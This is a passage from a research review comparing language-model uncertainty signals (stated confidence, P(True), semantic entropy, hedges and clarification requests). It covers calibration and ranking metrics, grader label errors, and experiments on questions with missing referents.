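Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% confidence to 40 answers, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

A calibrated signal can still be useless for finding errors. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and states 60% confidence every time, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. ECE can also miss miscalibration, because overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out. ECE applies only to probabilities, so a hedge or an entropy value must first be converted into one.

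The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. If a model states a probability p that its answer is right, and the true chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. A model therefore does best, on average, by stating the true probability. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score alone doesn't show which of the two is at fault. It also depends on the share of answers that are right, so scores from an easy and a hard question set aren't comparable.

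Meyer and colleagues calculated all of these measures for several signals on the same DeepSeek answers. One signal was the confidence the model stated with its answer. Another, called P(True), was the probability that the answer was correct, which they requested in a second call. The third was the share of three further samples that agreed with the answer.

| Signal for DeepSeek Flash | ECE (lower is better) | Brier (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
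|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.956 |
| P(True) | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.920 |
| Agreement of three samples | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.765 |

Agreement was better calibrated than P(True) but worse at ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones. P(True) was too low overall, averaging 0.776 when the accuracy was 0.909. A constant confidence of 0.909 would have a Brier score of 0.083, which is better (lower) than P(True)'s. But P(True) is still more useful for choosing which answers to check, because a constant can't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, and its level could be corrected afterwards. The differences in AUROC are imprecise because there were only nine errors.

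### Selective risk and coverage

Systems often use uncertainty to decide which answers to withhold. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines two measures of the outcome. Coverage is the share of answers the system keeps because their confidence reaches a cut-off. Selective risk is the error rate among those it keeps.

In the five-answer example, the order from least to most uncertain is correct, correct, wrong, correct, wrong. The risk is 0 if the system keeps only the first answer or the first two, 1/3 if it keeps three, 1/4 if it keeps four, and 2/5 if it keeps all five. The average of these five values, called the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is 0.20. A perfect ordering would give 0.13, and a random ordering would give 0.40 on average, the same as the overall error rate.

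Selective risk, the error rate on answered questions, has to be reported with coverage, the share of questions answered, since a model can reach a low error rate by answering only the easiest questions. Selective risk can also rise while the share of all questions answered wrongly falls. When Sadi and colleagues removed the main referent from their questions, coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3% and selective risk rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. But the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models often asked for clarification instead of answering.

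The same study shows that withholding answers based on a weak signal may lower the error rate only slightly. Its reported rates imply that about 44% of all attempted answers were wrong. Withholding every hedged answer would have removed about one answer in six and lowered the error rate among the rest to 40.2%.

Ties cause a further difficulty, because the curve depends on which tied answers the system keeps first. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) studied a model that classified tissue images. One of its confidence signals had only four distinct values, and more than 91% of the scores were tied. To keep the order of the data file from influencing the result, the researchers shuffled the tied items 200 times and averaged the results. Meyer and colleagues average over all possible orders for their AURC.

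### Discrimination within a question

A signal can score well on all of these measures by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it doesn't separate good answers from bad ones to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025), a paper on choosing between several sampled answers, illustrates this with two types of question. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. The confidence signal is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one.

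This signal is perfectly calibrated. If there are equally many answers of each type, 95% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones belong to hard questions, so the yes/no shortcut gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.95 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.95. But the signal wouldn't help someone choose among ten different answers to the same question, because all ten have the same score.

Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measure within-question discrimination. They sample many answers to each question, form pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, and count how often the correct one has the higher confidence:

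WQD = (pairs in which the correct answer has higher confidence) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question)

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute no pairs. The researchers tested nine open models of 2 to 123 billion parameters on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, with 30 samples per question. They weighted each sample's vote by its confidence score, a method they call confidence-informed self-consistency, and measured how many samples this saved compared with an unweighted majority vote.

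| Confidence signal, given after the answer | ECE after rescaling | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the generated text | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated signal was the worst at picking out correct answers and saved the fewest samples. P(True) here is the probability the model assigns to the token "1" when asked whether its answer is correct, so it can take many more values than a stated 0 or 1.

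More recent models show a similar gap. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested five reasoning models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 26B, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They computed the uncertainty signal from the token probabilities of the generated text. For every model and every way of combining the probabilities, the signal separated questions by difficulty better than it separated correct from wrong answers to the same question. With GPT-OSS-20B, its ability to tell correct from wrong answers to the same question was close to chance. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, and the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end.

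Signals of doubt about the answer can help rank several answers to the same question, which signals of doubt about the question can't do. A probe on the last token of the question gives every answer the same score, so its within-question discrimination is exactly 0.5 when ties count as half. The same is true of semantic entropy and of verbal uncertainty averaged over several replies. A hedge or a post-answer confidence can differ from one answer to the next, but most studies of factual questions grade only one answer per question, so they can't detect this advantage. That matters little if the only decision is whether to answer a question or look it up, but choosing among several answers to the same question requires a signal that differs between them.

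Pooling subjects can mislead in a similar way. If a model is less accurate on medicine than on geography, a signal that is simply lower for medicine will have a good AUROC across the two, even if it can't separate right from wrong answers within either subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 models, reports results by subject because an average can hide subjects in which confidence carries little information.

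### Errors in the labels

Every measure so far depends on knowing which answers are wrong. In practice, a program or another language model compares each answer with a reference and sometimes makes mistakes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mistakes unrelated to the uncertainty signal from those correlated with it.

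Unrelated mistakes pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that are really wrong, and b the share labelled wrong that are really correct. The result that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − a − b) + (a + b)/2

If half the answers are wrong and the grader mislabels 10% at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) describes this case. The measured AUROC falls further when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and the grader again mislabels 10%. It marks 90 correct answers and 90 of the 100 incorrect ones as wrong, so half of the answers it marks wrong are actually correct. The measured AUROC is then 0.65. Two signals usually keep their order despite these grading errors,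 but the difference between their AUROCs shrinks.

Grading mistakes that correlate with an uncertainty signal can reverse the ranking of two signals. The best-documented cause of this correlation is answer length. Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, in the same order, and usually penalises extra words. Some uncertainty scores also rise with length, because the probability of a whole text falls with every added token. Long answers can therefore be scored as uncertain and graded as wrong even when they are correct. Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods on four models of about 7 billion parameters. Using answer length as the uncertainty score was competitive under graders that count shared words, but came last when a language model judged the answers.

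This bias especially affects hedged answers, because a hedge adds words. If the reference answer is "quinine" and a model replies "I think it was quinine, but I'm not certain", one of the reply's nine words matches, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 2 × (1/9) × 1 / (1/9 + 1) = 0.2. The cut-off in *The Illusion of Progress* is 0.3, so the grader would mark this correct answer as wrong, while the single word "quinine" would score 1. Hedges would then seem to predict errors partly because their extra words led the grader to mark correct answers as wrong.

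*The Illusion of Progress* shows that changing the grader can change which signal scores higher. With Mistral-7B on NQ-Open and ROUGE labels, the AUROC was 0.85 for perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's wording is under the model that generated it, and 0.84 for semantic entropy. With labels from GPT-4o mini, perplexity fell to 0.58 and semantic entropy to 0.73. Three people also graded 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o mini disagreed, and they agreed with GPT-4o mini's labels much more often.

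Researchers could also pick the grader that favours their method. Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately did this with 14 methods. Their reference grading was an average over several language-model judges. Under that grading, one method, which uses the probability of the least likely token in an answer, ranked in the top three in 12.5% of the comparisons. When they chose the grader most favourable to the method each time, this rose to 50%.

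Overly strict grading can also favour whichever signal gives lower confidence. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B to questions from TriviaQA and two other sets. A grader that required an exact match with the reference rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The researchers used exact-match labels to choose how to adjust the confidence the models stated after answering. On new answers, the chosen adjustments seemed to improve the Brier score by 0.239 when measured with exact-match labels, but made it 0.103 worse when measured with human labels for the same answers.

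For two signals a and b, they show that each answer shifts the difference in Brier scores by

−2 × (p_a − p_b) × (s − Y)

before averaging, where s is the grader's label and Y the true one. Take a correct answer to which the adjusted signal gives 0.72 and the original gives 1.00. With the true label, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0, so the original does better. If the grader marks the answer wrong, they become 0.52 and 1, and the adjusted signal does better. The shift is −0.56 in its favour. Answers on which both signals agree have no effect. On a second set of questions the harm under human labels was smaller, 0.017, and the interval included zero, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

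### What a fair comparison needs

Two signals should be compared on the same answers to the same questions, because changing the prompt to ask for a different signal can also change the answers. When Cacioli asked for one of ten verbal classes instead of a percentage, accuracy fell from at least 59% to below 5% in five of the seven models. Comparing the AUROCs of the two formats would have meant comparing different sets of errors. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* makes the same point about curves of accuracy against coverage, since the score for a random ordering changes with the accuracy of the answers. It is safer to fix the answers first and then collect each signal. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) does this for open models, scoring P(True), stated confidence and an estimate of whether the model knows the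 answer against the same set of answers.

The two signals also need to be tested against the same labels. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes two common ways to give a question a single label when a model has answered it many times. One grades the model's most likely answer, and the other takes the majority verdict over the samples. For the question about mauveine, Llama 3.1 answered "quinoline" at low randomness and "quinine" in all ten samples, so the first method would give the label "wrong" and the second "correct". The paper also uses one judge to label the training answers and another to label the test answers, because a signal trained and tested with the same judge could learn that judge's mistakes and score higher for repeating them.

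A results table should have a separate column for the number of abstentions in each signal's test set, so readers can see how much of a result comes from refusals. For verbal uncertainty, counting "I don't know" separately from requests for clarification would also help.

Differences between signals need paired confidence intervals. In a paired bootstrap, the researcher draws questions at random with replacement, calculates both AUROCs on that draw and records the difference, then repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. An unusually hard set of questions may lower both AUROCs, but because both signals use the same draw, much of that change cancels in the difference. If there are several answers per question, the researcher should draw whole questions rather than individual answers, since answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong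 together.

Meyer and colleagues used 2,000 such draws. Averaging DeepSeek's stated confidence with the agreement of its samples raised the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973. The interval for the change ran from −0.029 to 0.086, so the data are compatible with a small loss or a substantial gain. *Operadic consistency* (2026) reports paired intervals for every combination of signals it tests, so readers can see which improvements are distinguishable from zero.

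Finally, researchers have to check the grader for mistakes. Meyer and colleagues inspected every apparent error by hand. Of DeepSeek's 14, four were correct answers that the matching program had rejected, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell", and one belonged to a question with a disputed answer. Without this check, any correct answer that was given confidently but marked wrong would have counted as overconfidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports a check in which people labelled 300 replies without knowing which model, condition or grader they came from. The sample deliberately included replies on which two graders disagreed.

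Such a check should report the direction of the mistakes as well as their number. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), the judge gpt-oss-20b accepted only one wrong answer or abstention among 300 examples but rejected 25 correct answers. Those mistakes make an estimate of the model's accuracy conservative. But in a comparison of Brier scores, each of the 25 rejections would favour the signal that had been less confident in the correct answer.

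## Do doubts about the question or hedges on the answer flag wrong answers?

Hedges are only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In the five open models that Sadi and colleagues tested, three-quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Doubts about the question are harder to assess, because a model that writes "Which chief do you mean?" usually gives no answer to mark right or wrong. The distinction here is whether the words refer to the question or the answer, regardless of when the signal appears or where in the model researchers read it.

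### Questions with a missing referent

Sadi and colleagues recorded hedges and requests for clarification on the same questions. At the end of May 2026 they put 142 questions to two Gemma models, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b, and told them only to answer accurately and concisely. Of these questions, 59 came from TriviaQA, 49 from the exam collection MMLU and 34 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Each model replied to each question both in full and without its main referent, which gave 710 replies per version. The two versions share an answer key, so any difference in error rates can't come from one set covering harder facts.

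| | Full question | Referent missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model declined or asked for clarification | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Error rate among the answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers that contain a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| Correct answers that contain a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |

When a question was shortened to leave out its referent, about a third of the models' responses were requests for it. The rest were answers, which were wrong more often than answers to the full question. In the 469 cases where the same model answered both versions, it was right only on the full version in 97 and only on the shortened version in 20.

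Wrong answers to shortened questions are slightly unusual errors because the answer key stays the same. For example, "Sioux" counts as wrong for "Of which tribe was this chief?", although it would be right for Sitting Bull. The model has answered about a different chief from the one the researchers removed from the question.

The models hedged slightly more of their wrong answers when the referent was missing (27.3% against 22.3%), but the difference is small enough to be chance. One would hope for more hedging here, since these answers are guesses. The yes/no shortcut gave an AUROC of 0.57 for full questions, 0.55 for shortened ones and 0.57 for both together.

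Based on the reported percentages, hedged answers were wrong about 64% of the time, whether or not the question was complete. Unhedged answers were wrong about 35% of the time when the question was complete and 49% of the time when it wasn't. A user who trusted unhedged answers would therefore have been misled more often when the question was incomplete.

The five models asked for clarification at similar rates but differed more in how often they hedged:

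| Model | Declined or asked, referent missing | Error rate, full question | Error rate, referent missing | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |

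Gemma 4 31B hedged about 39% of its wrong answers, more than twice Nemotron's share. Its hedges may not be better predictors of error, though, because it may also have hedged more of its correct answers.

Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions also noted that the question was incomplete, either by naming the referent the model had assumed or by mentioning the missing context first. That is too few to test whether doubts about the question predict wrong answers.

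### How much rests on the relabelling

To find the 247 replies that they relabelled as abstentions, most of which the raters had marked as wrong, the researchers reviewed 468 replies that contained clarifying or refusing language, with an AI assistant flagging candidates. Of the 247, 238 were replies to shortened questions. The models abstained on 239 shortened questions in total, so practically the whole clarification rate of 33.7% depends on this step. (The one other abstention was a reply from Qwen3-Next that hit the token limit before producing any text.)

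The correction was right, and it changes the results a great deal. If all 238 replies had stayed in the data as wrong answers, the error rate on shortened questions would have been about 68% instead of 52%. The hedging results could have changed just as much, because a typical reply of this kind begins "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", which a rater might well code as hedged. If all 247 had counted as hedged wrong answers, 49% of wrong answers would have carried a hedge, and the AUROC would have been 0.69. Readers would have concluded that hedges work fairly well, although most of the improvement would have come from replies that expressed doubt about the question and gave no answer.

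The study has other limits. All the questions were in English, all the models were open, and a single cloud service ran them with randomness off and reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The raters could tell from a question's wording whether its referent was missing. Their "qualified" code also covers weak hedges such as "likely", so the 75.3% of wrong answers "without a hedge" includes some that a reader would find slightly doubtful. The shortened questions vary in how much they leave out, and some still point strongly to one answer.

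Fourteen of the MMLU questions referred to answer options that the models never saw ("Which of the following..."), so even the full version was unanswerable. Excluding these questions lowers the error rates to 34.1% and 48.8% but leaves the gap about the same.

### When the doubt replaces the answer

Researchers measure how well hedges predict errors by comparing the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers. They can't do this with requests for clarification, because there is no answer to grade. Grading only the answered questions creates a selection problem that no choice of measure can fix, since these questions may be easier or harder than those that led to requests for clarification.

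The 239 abstentions on shortened questions show how much is unknown. Treat each as a flag, and suppose the researchers had then made the models answer anyway. The AUROC of the flag depends entirely on how many of those forced answers would have been wrong:

| Assumed error rate of the forced answers | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 43% | 0.40 |
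| 52% | 34% | 34% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 47% | 10% | 0.69 |

If the models had answered the questions where they asked for clarification and got 52% wrong, the same error rate as on the questions they did answer, then a request for clarification wouldn't help predict whether an answer is wrong. If they had got 90% wrong, it would be a clearly better predictor than hedging. A high rate seems more likely, since a model that doesn't know which chief the user means has to guess, but the data fit all three rows equally well.

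The obvious remedy is to ask every question twice, once with permission to ask for clarification and once without. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) did this with pictures in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*. A model had to pick which of three colour grids a person had described ("Bottom left is bright pink"). In the first round the model had to choose, and the researchers took the majority vote of five attempts. In the second they told it to ask a question if it was uncertain. They could then check how often its forced choices had been right on the items it later queried.

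| Model | Asked for clarification | Forced accuracy, all items | Forced accuracy, queried items | AUROC implied by these figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (about 480 items) | 13% | 91% | 71% | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (full set) | 24% | 71% | 63% | 0.55 |

GPT-5-mini's clarification requests were a moderately good sign that it would otherwise have chosen wrongly. The Qwen model's requests were barely better than chance, and on the smaller set of items that GPT-5-mini also saw, Qwen was slightly more accurate on the items it asked about than overall. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen almost never asked. The tasks were not factual question answering, and the models had permission to ask, so these results can't replace the numbers missing from the study by Sadi and colleagues. They do show that how well a clarification request predicts an error can be measured, and that it depends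 heavily on the model.

A clarification request may also point to the wrong problem. Ali and colleagues judged only 42% of the larger Qwen model's questions relevant to the task. Many were generic, like "which grid do you mean?" After one of the researchers replied to all 116 requests, clarifying the description where necessary, the model's accuracy on those items fell from 78% to 74%. The requests may have indicated some difficulty without identifying what it was.

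Other models' requests for clarification are more specific. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which studied models placing pieces in a collaborative task, nearly all the requests named the easily confused piece, and generic hedges made up less than 1% of every model's replies. Requests were more frequent when a model's stated beliefs were spread over more pieces, but those beliefs only weakly predicted which placements would be wrong.

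One indirect clue for factual questions comes from *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on the same questions with and without permission to decline. On questions that demanded a lot of knowledge, the models were more accurate when they had to answer, so they had been declining some questions they could get right. Abstaining therefore doesn't always avoid an error. However, the paper reports this result only for all abstentions together. A breakdown by the model's stated reason for declining would have come close to solving the selection problem.

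### Blaming the question

A question can be flawed in several ways. It can be ambiguous, like "Who played Spiderman?", whose answer depends on the film. It can be underspecified, like the question about the unnamed chief. It can rest on a false premise, like a request for details about a place that doesn't exist. Or it can have no knowable answer, like "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?" Asking for clarification is appropriate only for the first two. A false premise should be corrected, and the right reply to an unanswerable question is "nobody knows."

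If models reliably recognised such faults, a doubt about the question would at least indicate that the question is faulty. Ren and colleagues tested whether they do on 18 models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each question, the model had to either answer or choose one of two labels. One label meant that the question has no single answer, and the other that an answer exists but is beyond the model's ability. Both labels are verbal signals, but the models were prompted to use them and gave them instead of an answer.

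The researchers scored each label with an F1 score, which combines how many cases the model catches with how often the label is right. They adjusted it for the different numbers of faulty and answerable questions, and with that adjustment it simplifies to

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

For the label meaning that the question is faulty, r is the share of faulty questions that receive it, and f is the share of the model's failures on answerable questions that wrongly receive it. For the label meaning that the model has reached a limit, r is the share of the model's failures on answerable questions that receive it, and f is the share of faulty questions that wrongly receive it.

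Under this formula, a model that always blamed the question would have r = f = 1 and an F1 of 0.67. On knowledge questions, the 18 models scored between 0.45 and 0.78 for this label, many within a few points of 0.67. A model can score 0.70 by blaming almost everything on the question, so a score near that level doesn't by itself support the researchers' description of the models as reasonably good at spotting faulty questions.

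On the label for the model's own limits, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off scored 0.04, which by the formula means that it admitted its own ignorance on only 2 to 4% of the answerable questions it failed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 0.67. A model that never answered and chose between the two labels by coin toss would average 0.50 over both, and eight of the 18 models did worse than that on knowledge questions.

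One question was about a joke that an editor removed from Wikipedia's dragon page on a leap day before 2008. It has exactly one right answer, which hardly any model could be expected to know. Models often called the question "vague" or "unverifiable" instead of admitting that they didn't know. Reasoning at length before answering sometimes made this worse. On mathematics problems, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (80.0% against 78.9%), but it scored zero for recognising its own limits, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary version. GPT-5 mini, which also reasons, scored 0.90 on the same problems.

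Wrongly calling a question vague may do no harm if the goal is only to predict errors. A model that calls the dragon question vague because it doesn't know the answer would very likely have answered wrongly, so its doubt still helps predict the error. But a user who believes the complaint will rephrase a clear question and get no further, when looking up the answer would have helped.

### Signals that respond to faulty questions

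If the wording doesn't reliably indicate the source of the trouble, other signals might. To test this, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built 539 triplets of related questions for *Why Don't You Know?* One question in each triplet has a single answer, one has several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks information needed to answer it ("When was that building constructed?"). They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-14B.

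These models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3.5%, 0% and 0.7% of the ambiguous items, far below the 33.7% that Sadi and colleagues found. The difference probably reflects both the models, which were smaller and older, and the prompt, which demanded a one-sentence reply containing "only the answer".

With so few verbal doubts to study, Goloburda and colleagues compared about twenty other signals. They measured each by its prediction rejection ratio. Imagine rejecting the most uncertain replies first and plotting the accuracy of those that remain. If A is the area under that curve,

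PRR = (A_signal − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

so 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is a perfect ordering. The table compares three signals on the single-answer questions alone and on a mixture of those with the ambiguous ones.

| Signal | Llama: clear / mixed | Gemma: clear / mixed | Qwen: clear / mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model states after answering | 0.427 / 0.372 | 0.437 / 0.460 | 0.572 / 0.556 |
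| P(True) | −0.231 / −0.202 | 0.111 / 0.181 | 0.359 / 0.194 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 / 0.529 | 0.605 / 0.432 | 0.533 / 0.391 |

Semantic entropy became worse at flagging wrong answers in all three models when ambiguous questions were added, probably because a model often settles on one reading of an ambiguous question and answers it the same way every time. The stated probability held up much better. It was the best of all the signals on the mixture for Qwen, but among the weaker ones for Llama. Conversely, a model can look uncertain when a question has several right answers. If it spreads its probability evenly over N of them, each gets only 1/N, even though all are correct.

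These scores don't quite measure the detection of false answers, because Goloburda and colleagues counted any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, regardless of its content. By their figures, about three-quarters of Qwen's "wrong" replies in the mixture were direct answers to ambiguous questions. The stated probability therefore did well largely because Qwen gave lower numbers on ambiguous questions. Although this probability is formally about the answer, it also falls when the question is ambiguous, so a user can't tell from a low number whether the problem is in the answer or the question.

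In 2024, Tomani and colleagues had found a similar difference in Llama 2 models. Counting hedge words helped identify unanswerable questions, but statistical measures averaged over repeated samples were nearly the same for answerable and unanswerable ones.

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) reached much the same conclusion about sampling, using six open models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. It separates extrinsic hallucinations, where the model lacks the knowledge, from intrinsic ones, where its output contradicts or goes beyond the text it was given. Semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic hallucinations but performed poorly on intrinsic ones. When Qwen-2.5-7B answered questions about self-contradictory passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47, compared with 0.72 for a score based on attention, meaning how strongly each new word draws on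 the words before it. These passages tended to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

The tests for intrinsic hallucination all supply a passage, so the fault lies in that material and the task isn't closed-book. None of the signals compared is verbal. Expressions of doubt appear in the grading, where people marked replies to questions about things that don't exist as good if the model said it didn't know the thing, and as bad if it made up details. Hajji and colleagues treat these questions as tests of the limits of the model's knowledge. They could equally be called faulty questions, since they rest on a false premise, and then semantic entropy would have succeeded on at least one kind of fault.

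Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Volume*, use one measure for both problems. To test a question, they have Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase it 20 times, on the idea that an unclear question will produce paraphrases with scattered meanings. To test an answer, they sample 20 answers. In each case an embedding model turns the texts into vectors of length one, and the score is the logarithm of the squared volume that the vectors span:

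log det(VᵀV + εI)

The columns of V are the vectors, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite when two texts are identical. With only two vectors, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between them. Two close paraphrases with c = 0.9 give 0.19, and two less similar texts with c = 0.5 give 0.75, so a larger volume means more disagreement.

The measure worked far better on answers than on questions. For Llama-3.2-1B on TriviaQA, it separated wrong from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy, although the correctness labels came from ROUGE-L, which can mark long correct answers as wrong. It classified questions as ambiguous or clear with 58.0% accuracy in one collection and 55.7% in another. Half of the questions in each were ambiguous, so guessing would give 50%. Its F1 scores were 0.69 and 0.68, while calling every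 question ambiguous would score 0.67.

Li and colleagues also compare this with simply asking a model for a verdict. ChatGPT's best results at judging whether a question was ambiguous were 57.3% and 54.9%, almost as good as the volume's. Mistral-7B was right 68.7% of the time when asked whether answers to TriviaQA questions were hallucinated. The models and questions differ, so this doesn't establish that models generally judge answers better than they judge questions. More importantly, nobody checked whether the questions that scored as ambiguous were the ones that later received wrong answers.

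Part of the difficulty is that a question annotators call ambiguous may not be ambiguous to the model, as *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) points out. Its method has a second model read several sampled answers and decide whether they disagree because the question is ambiguous, because the first model lacks knowledge, or both. To check these decisions, the researchers clarified the questions and measured the uncertainty again. It fell sharply where the second model had attributed the disagreement to ambiguity, and only modestly where it had attributed it to a knowledge gap. A user could not tell from the wording of the first model's answer that its answers disagree, or why.

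| Study | Signal | Is it verbal? | What the researchers tested it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Label blaming the question or the model | Yes, on request, instead of an answer | Whether the question was faulty |
| Goloburda and colleagues | Stated probability | Yes, as a number | Wrong answers, and any answer to an ambiguous question |
| Goloburda and colleagues | Semantic entropy | No | The same |
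| Hajji and colleagues | Semantic entropy, attention | No | Unsupported answers |
| Li and colleagues | Spread of paraphrases or answers | No | Ambiguous questions and wrong answers, separately |
| Li and colleagues | Yes/no verdict | Yes, on request | The same |

### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

Another weakness of hedges as a flag is that the same words can go with very different error rates. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, to express their confidence in their answers with phrases such as "fairly certain". The researchers defined the confidence each phrase stands for as the share of answers containing it that were correct.

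The method worked reasonably well on new questions from the same set, where the average gap between the estimated confidence and the actual accuracy was 8.2 percentage points. The gap rose to 17.7 points when the values were applied to a different set, slightly worse than the 16.6 points for confidence that the models stated as a number.

A shift in the expressions' overall level of accuracy wouldn't affect AUROC, but their order changed too. Rankings of the expressions by accuracy had an average correlation of only 0.21 between sets, and 0.37 for the best model, Qwen2.5-32B. An expression that accompanied a model's more accurate answers in one set could therefore accompany its less accurate ones in another. An expression's accuracy was more closely related to the difficulty of the set, with an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy there.

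Very few expressions marked answers that were nearly always wrong. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set had any expression that was used at least ten times with an accuracy below 10%. This is partly because most of the sets are yes/no or multiple-choice, where even a blind guess is often right. The result may differ for open questions such as those in PopQA.

### The missing comparison

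No published study seems to have compared doubts about the question with hedges on the answer as predictors of the same wrong answers. The two phrase lists used by Ji and colleagues come closest to this distinction, but they leave for future work the question of how models represent doubt from different causes, such as underspecified questions and ignorance.

Existing methods could be combined to test this. Researchers would let each model reply freely to a set of clear and faulty questions, and annotators would record whether any doubt in a reply concerns the question, the answer, or both. The researchers would then require an answer to every question, as Ali and colleagues did with their grids, and grade all the answers. This would have to include questions the model had already answered, because telling it to commit can change its answer.

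## Is confidence stated before or after answering the better predictor?

Confidence stated after answering usually predicts wrong answers better than confidence stated before, but the advantage is small on factual questions. In the most complete comparison so far, post-answer confidence had a higher AUROC for all seven models, by about 0.05 on average.

The distinction in this section is about timing. Unless noted otherwise, both signals are numbers that the model states on request.

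### What each number estimates

Pre-answer confidence estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, while post-answer confidence estimates the chance that the answer it gave is right. Finlay and colleagues train pre-answer confidence using the model's success rate as the target. They point out that this rate reflects the current model's chances rather than the question's inherent difficulty, so more training could change it. They also find the difference between the two confidence values useful because it shows how much answering changed the model's stated confidence.

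The two estimates go back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which Kadavath and co-authors published in 2022. Their P(IK), short for "I know", is a pre-answer estimate that the model learns through extra training. Their P(True) is a post-answer estimate, for which the model judges its own response. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, compute it from the probabilities of the next token:

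P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

A survey chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions, models could evaluate their own answers rather well and could learn to predict whether they knew an answer before seeing the options.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, uses terms from psychology, calling pre-answer confidence a "feeling of knowing" and post-answer confidence a "judgement of learning". The second term is confusing because in research on people it means a prediction of how well someone will remember something later (*Metacognition in LLMs*, 2026).

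### The limit on a question-only signal

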